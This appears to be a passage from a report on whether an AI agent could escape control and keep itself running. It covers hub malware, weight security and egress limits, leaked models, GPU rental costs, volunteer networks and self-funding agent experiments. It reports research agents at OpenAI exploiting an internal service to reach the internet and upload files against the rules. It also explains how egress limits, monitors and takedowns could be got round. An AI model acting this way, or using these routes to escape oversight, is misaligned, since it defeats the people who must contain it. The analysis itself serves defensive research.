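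### Malware and abandoned names on model hubs

People who abuse model hubs usually want to reach the hubs' users rather than use the storage. Developers download models from Hugging Face every day and tend to trust the popular ones, so a convincing fake can reach many computers quickly.

According to the blog Hive Security, a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" appeared on Hugging Face on 7 May 2026, with a description copied word for word from that of a genuine OpenAI model. Within 18 hours it was the site's top trending repository, with over 244,000 downloads. It contained a program that stole passwords and other private data from Windows computers. The security company HiddenLayer found the malicious code, and the repository has since been removed. The attackers had inflated its popularity with automated downloads and likes, so the number of real victims is unknown and may be far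 lower than the download count.

A summary accompanying HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) dates the discovery to 7 May 2025. This is almost certainly a misprint, because HiddenLayer also found six related repositories under the same account that dated from 24 April 2026. Those six had apparently been on the site for about two weeks. The fake that reached the top of the trending list drew attention within a day, which suggests that its popularity shortened its time online.

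Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but the scanner has missed some. Hive Security describes a case, reported by the company ReversingLabs, in which two harmful models got through because the attackers had packaged them in an unusual way. Many older model files can contain code that runs when someone opens them, so a program can hide in what looks like a list of numbers. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers. This protects the person who loads the model, but it doesn't show whether the uploader had any right to the weights.

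Abandoned account names are a subtler problem. When a user deletes a Hugging Face account, somebody else may be able to register the same name and upload different files at the old address. Software may keep fetching models from that address without anyone checking who now owns it. Unit 42 showed that this could work against model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. Another company, Legit Security, discovered the problem independently and estimated that it might affect tens of thousands of developers. These were researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals have exploited the weakness. Developers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of the model they want, so that a replacement fails to load.

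Some newer sites host "skills", ready-made instructions and programs that an AI agent can add to its harness. Attackers planted 341 malicious skills on one of these sites, ClawHub, and investigators attributed 335 of them to a single operation. Some of the skills stole passwords, and others used agents to mine cryptocurrency. Hive Security considers a malicious skill more dangerous than a malicious model file in one respect, because an agent may run the skill thousands of times a day, while a model file does its damage when somebody loads it.

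Programmers also sometimes publish code that contains access tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf without a password. Sugue reports that thieves had collected working credentials from public GitHub repositories. Somebody who finds the token for a model hub account may be able to read the owner's private files or publish under the owner's name, depending on what the token permits. The owner can shut the intruder out by cancelling the token, but can't recall files that others have already downloaded.

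### Miners and agents compared

Cryptocurrency mining suits unreliable computers unusually well because each machine can work by itself. When one disappears, the miner loses only a few minutes of calculation. PURPLEURCHIN could therefore use thousands of weak machines that each lasted only hours.

Free accounts like these can't run a large model. The ones Sysdig studied came with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so it would not fit on one of them, although an 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision would. Having 130,000 separate free accounts doesn't help much, because a model that needs several GPUs also needs fast links between them, and if one GPU drops out, the whole copy usually stops until it is replaced. Even on Petals, enough members have to be online at the same time to hold every part of the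 model.

The hijacked Ray clusters are a more worrying precedent. Some had A100s, powerful NVIDIA GPUs made for AI work, and their owners had already connected the machines and set them up for large jobs. But the clusters were also busy with their owners' work, and Lumelsky and Elbaz found several criminal groups shutting down one another's miners and blocking rivals from coming back. One intruder's connection had been open for 22 hours, which is a long time for a miner but not for an agent trying to run indefinitely. The campaign may have lasted 14 months, but nobody has published how long miners typically stayed on a single cluster.

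LLMjacking is probably the closest match to what an agent would need, because a stolen key would let it use a hosted frontier model without any GPUs of its own. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that ran on stolen keys. The case shows that stolen access can power an agent, but not that an agent could keep itself supplied with keys, since a human criminal obtained them and chose to use the tool.

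It is also hard to judge how long an agent would last on a stolen key, because in most published cases an enormous bill exposed the theft. Half a million calls in eight hours is about 17 every second, far more than a single agent would normally make. The low-level use that Sysdig watched in 2024 went on for months before the first big spike, but Sysdig was monitoring it deliberately. An ordinary customer might have cancelled the key much sooner or never noticed.

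Mining looks like a poor way for an agent to support itself. Segerie's argument requires each copy to earn at least what it costs to run, and PURPLEURCHIN earned far less than the market price of the computing it used. An agent that paid for its hardware would lose money mining such coins. If it stole the hardware instead, it could ignore the price, as the miners did, but it would have to keep replacing any hardware it lost.

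The miners were good at replacing what they lost, which seems to be the part of their record most relevant to a runaway agent. GitLab and GitHub closed the Ray group's accounts, but the people who ran it were elsewhere and still had their software and the means to open new accounts. Closing an account would do much more damage to an agent whose only running copy was on it, because someone else would have to start any copy stored elsewhere.

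## Could a public repository hold a copy of a model?

A public repository can hold a copy of a model, since hubs are built to store models. How much this would help a runaway agent depends on whether its weights are open or closed. An agent built on an open-weight model would not need to smuggle out its weights, because anyone can already download them, whereas one built on a closed model would first have to get its weights off its developer's machines. Developers have concentrated their defences on preventing that step.

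### Open-weight models

Suppose an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi K3 uploaded the model's weights to a new repository on Hugging Face. Deleting that repository would leave the original in place, and even if Hugging Face deleted both, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. The research organisation RAND left open models out of its 2024 study of how to protect model weights because it sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once the developer has released it to the public.

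The agent could add only what differs from the public version. It might upload its harness, instructions and memory. If the agent or someone else had trained the model further, the agent might also upload the modified weights, which could be as large as the original file.

Deletion is much more effective against files like these, because there may be only one copy. Segerie was probably right that nobody could remove every copy of an open model. But if a hub deleted the only copy of an agent's notes, a later run on the same public weights would have to start from nothing. The files would be hard to recognise, since modified models and agents' session records are both common on hubs.

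### How laboratories guard closed weights

RAND concentrated on weights because they contain the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who had the weights would need only the hardware to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which might be possible to work out from the weights.

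Weights are also easier to protect than many other secrets. They make up one very large file, and most employees who use a model don't need to read it, because they can send prompts through an interface that returns only answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with research ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and which an employee could sometimes give away in a short conversation.

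The 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts. It identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker explained that a company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can cope with more advanced criminal groups or insiders. Level 5 is for a company that is a priority target for a state's hackers. The speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* of May 2026 was a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres.

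Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also uses encryption, watches its network for intruders, and sets up decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Encryption protects a stored file from someone without the decryption key, but it protects the weights less on a machine that is running the model, because that machine has to be able to read them.

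Anthropic designed these measures to stop most criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded states that specifically target the company, as well as "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. The list of attackers does not include AI agents. An agent that does research on machines holding the weights has roughly the access that would put a human employee outside the standard's scope. Two-person approval would also hinder an agent, but a company could meet this standard without showing that it could contain its own models.

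Outsiders have also found it hard to tell whether Anthropic meets the standard. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argued that it probably does not. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against the groups the standard covers, but added that the judgement was not theirs to make. METR's access in early 2026 gave some independent evidence, at least about the rule requiring two people to approve access to the weights.

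Anthropic has since reorganised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The July 2026 version moves its notes on the safety levels to an appendix and has a long section on "Risk Reports", including how outsiders should review them. Anthropic says the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request such a review since April.

### How an egress limit works

Egress bandwidth controls restrict how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic considered them more experimental than its other measures. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says they "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". A thief has to move an enormous file, and security staff can block the transfer if they notice the unusual traffic. The controls were still preliminary in May 2025. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights unnoticed became very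 difficult, even for someone who had broken into its systems. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection.

Sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. With a limit of 10 GB a day, which averages about 0.93 megabits per second, it takes 100 days.

The same calculation for three open models gives an idea of how much the protection depends on size:

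| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter model, 16 bits per weight | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 5.4 days |
| Kimi K2.6, 4 bits per weight | 594 GB | 1 hour 19 minutes | 59 days |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3 hours 28 minutes | 156 days |

A daily limit on outgoing data gives the developer more time to notice a transfer but does not prevent one, so its value depends on how quickly the developer notices. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how long that can take. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had reached the internet on 8 July, and that on 20 July it had connected them with the attack. In those 12 days, an agent limited to 10 GB a day could have sent 120 GB, or about an eighth of a 1 TB file of model weights, which is of little use because the model needs the rest to work properly. Without the limit, an agent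 sending data at 1 gigabit per second could have sent the whole file on the first day.

OpenAI's agents had first used the same internal service to get online on 26 May, 55 days before 20 July, which would have been long enough to send more than half the file. Around that time, an internal team had noticed some of the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI did not stop it. The agents were mostly looking for help with their tests, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that even 100 days is not a very wide margin if people see a warning and don't act on it.

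An egress limit based on the size of the developer's own file may also give less time than expected, because storing the weights at lower precision can cut their size by about three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality. The limit must cover every route out of the network and apply to total traffic rather than to each connection separately. Nobody whose traffic is limited should be able to change the limit.

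Ordinary traffic makes this harder. RAND pointed out that companies sell access to their models over the internet, so they can't just disconnect them. Ten gigabytes of plain text is about 2.5 billion tokens, at four characters per token, and a popular model could easily send its customers more than that in a day. A limit this low seems more practical for research machines than for those that serve customers, unless the company counts answers to customers separately.

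A limit designed for weights also does little to stop small uploads. In July, agents put a 16 MB private archive on Hugging Face, and a limit of 10 GB a day would have allowed 625 such archives daily. An agent could probably upload its notes and harness just as easily.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The machines OpenAI used to test its agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. The agents got online by exploiting flaws in that service. An egress limit on the test machines alone might have missed this traffic, because it went to another part of OpenAI's network.

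OpenAI's plan of action, part of its August report, is meant to close such indirect routes. Research computers may connect only to approved destinations. High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another system, though some of it can use a service that provides stored copies of web pages. OpenAI enforces these rules with separate layers of controls, designed to hold even if an agent takes over one of the machines. It also looks for unusually large transfers and other signs of exfiltration on the connections it allows. The plan gives no figure for how much data may leave in a day.

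The company is also trying to react faster. Automated monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, including data exfiltration, and should notify staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is much better than 12 days, but 450 GB could leave in that time at 1 gigabit per second, so network restrictions are still necessary.

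OpenAI also had to secure the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. By 23 July, it had reported that every job using that family of models had stopped, and it had locked down the weights. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version of the model that it had found still in light use. It had missed this version for six days, even though it was searching its own computers with the full cooperation of everyone involved. It then moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys.

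These changes address the weaknesses the agents exploited, and the attention to indirect routes seems especially sensible. But this account is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI describes several of the measures as still in progress.

### When people put unreleased weights online

Two well-known leaks show what happens when a developer's weights turn up on public sites without permission. People were responsible for both.

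Meta announced its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. On 3 March, somebody began sharing them through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also upload it to others, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that 4chan users were already claiming to run the model on their own machines. Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

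Meta began sending takedown requests over the leaked LLaMA weights on 6 March. Hugging Face removed the repositories that Meta had identified, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. Later that month, GitHub took down a repository containing a script for downloading them. The takedowns did not remove copies from people's own computers or stop BitTorrent users from sharing the file. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, "irreversibly leaked" models that were among the best of their time, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

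An unknown user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the Mistral model to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024 under the name "miqu-1-70b", and somebody posted a link on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and did unusually well on tests. Some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized", where quantized means that the weights are stored at lower precision.

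Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak about three days after the upload. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access and said the file was a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark may help a developer find out whose copy leaked, but it can't undo the leak.

Mensch suggested that the person who had posted the model "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask Hugging Face to remove it. The history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* records his suggestion as an accepted change to the model's page, and the files were still there a year later. They come in three sizes, from 25.5 to 48.8 GB. A model with 70 billion parameters would take up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so even the largest file is about a third of the full size.

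Mistral might not have been able to withdraw the model even if it had tried. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the repository's page, one user proposed removing the model out of respect for Mistral. Others replied that they had already downloaded it, would share it through BitTorrent, or would upload it again themselves. People also built new models from it, including wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, which came with a mock warning that it "contains leaked weights" and nobody should use it. That version was still on the site in 2026.

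The public found both models within a day or so because somebody had advertised them. Neither case shows that a developer would notice an unadvertised copy, and other leaks may have gone unnoticed because the leakers kept quiet. A tighter egress limit at Mistral would not have prevented the leak, because the company had already sent the weights to a customer. Meta had also given LLaMA's weights to researchers outside the company. A developer that shares its weights relies partly on every organisation that receives them to keep them secure.

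### Storage quotas and removal rules

Hugging Face gives free accounts 100 GB of private storage. Its paid individual plan includes up to 10 TB of public and 1 TB of private storage. According to Hugging Face, extra storage starts at $12 per terabyte per month for public files and $18 for private ones. Files can be no larger than 500 GB, but users can split a model into several files. Hugging Face recommends keeping each file below 200 GB.

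A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would fit in a free account's private storage. Kimi K3 would not, but it would fit in the paid plan's public storage. Quotas like these help a host control its costs and discourage waste, but they are not much of an obstacle to storing one copy of a model.

Hugging Face also has rules on what people may upload. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) require users to own their content or have the right to post it, and allow the company to remove anything it is concerned about. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, describes how copyright complaints work in *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. The copyright owner emails Hugging Face to request removal. If the uploader objects, the owner has 14 US business days to start legal action, after which Hugging Face may restore the files. The company publishes notices it has received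 in a dataset called *takedown-notices*, which includes 2022 entries for the AI companies Stability AI and NovelAI.

A copyright takedown request works only if the developer knows where its weights are, and its legal basis may be open to dispute. The person who posted the larger miqu model claimed that nobody can own the copyright in weights because a machine produces them. Hugging Face and GitHub did act on Meta's requests in 2023, and a host that shared the developer's concern could remove the files under its own terms whether or not copyright applied.

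Copyright is less useful against an agent's notes or a modified open model, because there may be no owner to complain. Hugging Face could still act under its content policy, which, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbids "excessive or irrelevant data in repositories". Anyone who can see a repository can report it, and according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion. For a private repository, the host would have to find the problem itself or hear about it from somebody with access. The host's scans for malicious code would not help much, because a file of ordinary weights need not contain any.

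Hugging Face promises to make reasonable efforts to delete the contents of a closed account's repositories within 90 days, but it does not promise to delete copies that other users have made. People may make more copies as soon as they expect a model to be removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that this happened after another hub, Civitai, announced that it would ban a category of models often used to make pornography of real people. Users organised to download the models before the ban took effect, and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

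### Why a stored copy does nothing by itself

A stored copy of a model can't copy itself, pay its storage bill or respond when somebody deletes it until a program loads it. If an agent running elsewhere was maintaining the repository, stopping that agent would leave the files unmaintained.

The files might still last a long time without maintenance, as miqu's did. Other people might also run the model just because it was good. LLaMA had users within days of leaking, and they had no interest in helping an AI escape. A leaked copy of a leading closed model would probably attract far more users. Most would run it in their own harness for their own purposes, and would not continue the original agent's project unless they also loaded its instructions and notes.

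## Could an agent get computing power and keep it?

A stored copy becomes an agent again only when a computer runs it. The agent could pay a company that runs a model for customers, rent GPUs and load the weights itself, or send requests to volunteers who lend their hardware. People do all of these things every day, and getting access for an afternoon is fairly easy. Keeping it for a year means paying continuously, and so far the AI agents that have publicly tried to earn their own upkeep have mostly fallen far short.

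### Answers from a hosted model

An agent that uses a hosted inference endpoint needs only its harness and an account with the company that runs the model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, is about such agents built with OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular in early 2026. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 KB, because the rest is public software. Even with a long history and a to-do list, these files would probably be less than a millionth the size of a large weights file.

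In exchange, the agent depends on its provider at every step. The provider can read each prompt, and if it refuses one or closes the account, the agent stops, even if its harness is still running somewhere else.

The harness could call another company's model instead. When the essay appeared, only the most capable models could keep an agent going for long, so a few companies could together have shut off most such agents. According to the essay, more models would probably reach that level, including open ones, which any company with the hardware can host.

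A provider that can see the traffic may still not recognise it, because such an agent looks to the companies involved like the many other web applications that send requests to a language model. If it isn't harming anybody or using much computing power, nobody has a particular reason to look at it. The provider can end the agent's run at once, but it probably won't until a payment fails, somebody complains or a monitor flags the prompts.

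### Rented GPUs

An agent on rented GPUs runs its own copy of a model, so no model provider sees the prompts or can withdraw the model. The company that owns the GPUs can still shut the machine down, and the company has a customer account and payment method on file. The agent also has to pay for the hardware even when it has no work to do.

The H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU with 80 GB of memory, cost $2.95 an hour to rent in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, renting eight for a year (8,760 hours) would cost about $207,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an average of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, which would bring the yearly cost to about $192,000 and $247,000, respectively.

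A small model is much cheaper to run. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the rental company Massed Compute's list prices on 8 October. An L40S, a smaller GPU with 48 GB of memory, cost $0.97 an hour. A 27-billion-parameter model would fit on one, because it takes up 27 GB at 8 bits per weight.

| Hardware | A model that fits | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
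| One L40S | 27 billion parameters, 8 bits | $0.97 | $8,500 |
| Eight H100s | Kimi K2.6, 4 bits, with little room to spare | $2.95 | $207,000 |
| Eight H200s | Kimi K2.6, 4 bits, comfortably | $3.62 to $6.88 | $254,000 to $482,000 |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K3 | $10.85 | $760,000 |

The lower H200 price comes from Massed Compute in October, and the higher one comes from EconoTimes in late November, after the price rose 14.7% in one week. The B300 is a proxy for the closely related GB300, which vLLM's guide recommends for Kimi K3.

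These costs are per machine, and one machine can serve many agents because a GPU can work on several texts together in little more time than it needs for one. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, using eight A100 GPUs and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The machine produced 4.18 tokens a second for one text and 100.6 in total for 32 texts at once. If 32 agents shared the eight H100s in the table, each one's share of the bill would be about $6,500 a year, but all 32 would stop if the machine's owner cancelled the rental.

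Money might not be enough, either. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), rental companies had sold out of every type of GPU they offered without a long contract, and customers were not giving theirs up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The price tables in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* assume that customers pay a quarter of the total in advance for contracts of three months or more. For a one-year contract on eight H100s at $2.35, that would be about $41,000. An agent that earned only enough to cover each week's bill could not get the cheaper contract rate, and in the spring of 2026 it might not have found a machine to rent at all.

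### Volunteers' machines

Volunteer networks such as Petals and AI Horde seem to let an agent get computing power without paying for it or relying on a provider. The two divide the work in very different ways, but neither would suit an agent that needed a large model and quick answers.

A language model is a stack of layers that process the text one after another, and BLOOM has 70 of them. On Petals, each volunteer's computer holds a run of consecutive layers. The user's computer turns the text into numbers and sends them to a volunteer with the first layers, who passes the results to someone with the next ones, and so on to the end of the stack. Each pass through the stack produces one token, and the process repeats for the next. Each message is only a few kilobytes, so the volunteers don't need especially fast connections, but the delays along the way add up.

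Borzunov and colleagues tried this with 14 machines in homes and university labs across Europe and North America. BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens a second, about a third of the speed of three A100s in one server. At that rate, an agent would take about ten minutes to write a 500-token action. In a separate test with ten users sharing ten consumer GPUs, a network delay of a tenth of a second cut each user's speed from 1.05 tokens a second to 0.34.

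Volunteers can also leave at any moment, and whatever their machines have stored about the current text is then lost. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a record of what it sent to each stage, so that a replacement machine can rebuild the lost data. The researchers tested this on a smaller version of BLOOM by making 1% of the transfers between machines fail. With texts of 1,024 tokens, their method slowed from 10.7 tokens a second to 2.17. The ordinary method, which starts over after each failure, had not finished after an hour.

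This works only if another volunteer has the missing layers. The researchers simulated a network of 206 volunteers, with about 100 online at busy times and as few as 15 at quiet ones. When the volunteers chose their layers at random, the network was unable to run the model most of the time. Petals makes volunteers switch to whichever layers are scarcest, which kept the simulated network mostly within 10–15% of the best possible speed.

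An agent on such a network would have to trust strangers. Volunteers who run the model's first layers may be able to reconstruct the user's text, which for an agent could include its plans and passwords. Volunteers could also return wrong results, by accident or on purpose. Borzunov and colleagues suggested testing them with disguised requests, or sending the same text through two separate chains of volunteers and comparing the answers, though the second method would at least double the work. The network also runs only the models that volunteers have loaded. Users can train small additions and keep them on their own machines, but an agent whose weights differed from the public version throughout the model would have to persuade volunteers to load its version.

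Petals may not have much of a future. As of May 2026, nobody had changed the project's code since 7 September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. This doesn't show how many volunteers are left, but somebody would probably have to update the software before it could run the large models of 2026.

AI Horde was still recruiting volunteers in September 2026. Each volunteer loads a whole model and completes a whole request, which avoids the delays between machines but limits the model to what one person's hardware can hold. AI Horde doesn't tell volunteers who sent a request, but their machines have to process the text to answer it. Volunteers can stop whenever they like. An agent that relied on AI Horde would also depend on the one organisation that runs it, much as it would with a commercial endpoint.

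### What agents have earned

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to support itself. Its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least equal its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. They vary widely with the kind of agent. Qu and colleagues cite roughly a dollar an hour for an agent that uses the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5, or $168 for a week of continuous operation.

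The paper also cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would have covered the MiniMax agent's costs and left about $32. But the agent's builder reported these figures, and they cover only one week. It seems unlikely that an agent could keep publishing at that rate for long without the platform or readers objecting.

Some benchmarks also suggest that agents can earn more than they cost. Qu and colleagues agree that this is true for a range of tasks but consider it weak evidence that agents can support themselves, because most benchmarks test one isolated task at a time. An agent working as a freelancer would also have to find customers, keep accounts open on several platforms and get paid. Many platforms check identities or ban automated users, and the people an agent deals with may try to trick it into sending them its money.

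The public experiments of 2026 are closer to the real problem, and their results are poor. An agent called Kai began work on 2 February with a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency from someone it described as a friend. It was supposed to cover its own server and model costs or eventually shut down. It signed up for every site it could find that offered agents small payments for tasks. *Day 12 as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) reported revenue of $0.

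Another agent, Sami, did slightly better. It cost about $30 a day and brought in about 63 cents a day (samiopenlife, 2026, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*).

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* is apparently also about Sami. In its account, a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and abandoned them. Five ran out of money, and the sixth survived by freelancing. If this is the same agent, the story doesn't fit Sami's own figures. The $600 and the $50 together would have covered only about a quarter of what Sami spent in 79 days, so somebody else must have paid the rest.

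Other agents have lasted by spending very little. In an experiment called "build or die", each agent pays for every use of a model from its budget and stops when it can no longer cover its costs. build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* reports that the eight highest-spending agents spent a total of $51.73 over 3,268 "wake cycles", in which the harness starts an agent to do some work, or about 1.6 cents a cycle. The experiment's first season has since gone offline, according to build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*.

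Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) describes a group of agents that shared a wallet and would stop when the money ran out. On 2 May the wallet held about $114, enough for about 113 days at the two remaining agents' budget of one euro a day. The wallet also accepts top-ups, so the balance doesn't show whether the agents had earned anything.

None of these was a controlled study. The agents, or the people behind them, wrote most of the accounts, and they may have played up a hopeless struggle for survival because it makes a good story. An agent that was making money might have no reason to publish its figures. The agents also used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

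The experiments also provide little evidence about crime. Kai was free to do as it liked only "within ethical bounds". Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to maximise revenue could drift into spam or fraud because they pay better, even if its developer never intended this. An agent that stole its computing power would need almost no revenue.

Revenue also limits how many copies could support themselves. A million dollars a year would pay for about 118 copies with one L40S each, or just under five servers with eight H100s each. A million copies on L40S GPUs would cost $8.5 billion a year. In the discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario about AIs spreading outside human control, one contributor thought that a model of roughly human ability would be too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million. Even that limit looks high for copies that had to cover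 their own costs, because three million of them would need about $25 billion a year for hardware alone, unless many agents shared each GPU.

### Cheaper answers and stronger small models

Hardware prices have fallen unevenly. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 dropped from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then hardly moved until March 2026. An agent could save much more by using a smaller model than from falling prices. In the table above, eight H100s cost 24 times as much as one L40S. If a 27-billion-parameter model became good enough for work that now needs Kimi K2.6, the agent could cover its costs with about 4% of the revenue.

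Hosted models can be cheaper still if the agent makes few calls. *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists Qwen3.8 27B at $0.45 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent calls the model once a minute, sending 50,000 tokens of instructions and notes and getting 500 back each time. That is 72 million tokens in and 720,000 out per day, which would cost about $34, compared with $23 to rent an L40S GPU. If the agent called the model only every ten minutes, the hosted model would cost $3.40 a day. CloudGPU was not the cheapest provider for any of the 16 models it offered, so the savings could be larger with another provider.

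Input accounts for almost all of the hosted bill, because the harness must resend the agent's instructions and notes with every call. Some providers charge less for repeated text, and keeping the notes short would also save money.

At 1.6 cents a cycle, an agent that ran one cycle an hour would cost about $140 a year. Sami was earning at a rate of about $230 a year, which would cover that, but Sami spent $30 a day to earn it, and an agent that did almost nothing might have earned almost nothing. At such low costs, an agent could more easily keep running on a gift or a small theft than on regular earnings.

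Cheaper models don't necessarily make it easier to turn a profit, either, because competitors save just as much and can lower their prices. But they do make a fixed sum of money last longer. $600 would last less than three weeks at the busy hosted agent's $34 a day, and almost six months at $3.40 a day.

### Is staying harder than getting in?

An agent only has to succeed once to get computing power, but to keep it, the agent must avoid a fatal mistake every day. If the risk of such a mistake is 1% a day, the chance of lasting a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.5%. Cutting the risk to 0.1% a day raises this to 69%. Real risks change over time and can cluster, but small daily risks matter much more over a year than over an afternoon.

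Bills are the most obvious of these risks. Qu and colleagues' condition is about expected revenue, so an agent could meet it and still run out of money. An agent that costs $23 a day to run and has $100 in reserve would run out on its fifth day without income, even if a customer was going to pay it $1,000 on the sixth. A human freelancer in the same position could ask the landlord to wait, but a hosting company may just switch the machine off.

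Credentials are another problem. Access keys expire, banks replace cards, and people may try to reclaim accounts they lent or had stolen. Qu and colleagues call this the "choke point" for an agent that can pay its own costs but still runs in one place. The agent stops if the host closes its only account, however much money it has, and it may have to prove its identity to open another.

An agent also has to maintain its software. People found many security flaws in OpenClaw, and *Personality self-replicators* lists such flaws as one way of shutting agents down, although the developers were patching them quickly. An agent remains open to attack if it doesn't install the patches, but installing them means trusting the developers, who might include code to stop agents like it. Companies that host models also retire old ones, and the replacement may not work as well with the same harness. An agent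 that runs a model on its own GPUs can keep using the old one but has to maintain the machine itself.

*On economics of A(S)I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that failed attempts make long tasks expensive. An agent's "reliability horizon", T₅₀, is the length of task that it completes half the time. In the simplest model, each additional T₅₀ halves the chance of success, so a task five times as long as the horizon succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, and somebody has to pay for the other 31. The post now also considers a gentler curve, in which a task of length t takes an average of 2 raised to the power (t/T₅₀)^κ attempts. With κ at 0.6, the same task would take about six attempts. The post still calls this a "cost wall", but says that the estimates come from a small sample.

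Running for a year would be an extremely long task by this measure, but the comparison isn't quite fair because an agent that saves its progress can repeat the step that went wrong instead of the whole year. The agent can recover this way from a bad piece of work or a crashed program, but not from losing the only account it runs on, because nothing would be left running to try again.

Making more copies of itself would help an agent survive removal. Qu and colleagues think a line of copies could last if it sets up new ones faster than people remove them, which they write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Even then, the line could die out while it has only a few copies. If each copy produces new ones at twice the rate at which people remove it, and removals are independent, a line that starts with one copy dies out half the time, and one that starts with ten dies out about once in a thousand. But removals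 would probably not be independent, because the copies might share a wallet, a model provider or a flaw in the harness, and whoever found one copy would know what to look for in the others.

These arguments make a good case that persistence is harder for an agent that has to support itself, but they are much less convincing when someone else pays. Companies forget about servers and keep paying for them, and even a simple program on such a machine can run for years. Sami ran for at least 79 days while covering about 2% of its costs, presumably because somebody was willing to pay the rest. *Personality self-replicators* mentions a developer who wanted to release self-copying agents on purpose, and such a person might be happy to pay the agents' bills for a while.

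An agent inside an AI company doesn't have to pay for its computing power either, though METR thought such an agent could not hide a large rogue deployment from people actively looking for one. An agent on a rented server might attract less attention, but it would have to get money to pay the rent.

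## How far do AI agents get in controlled tests?

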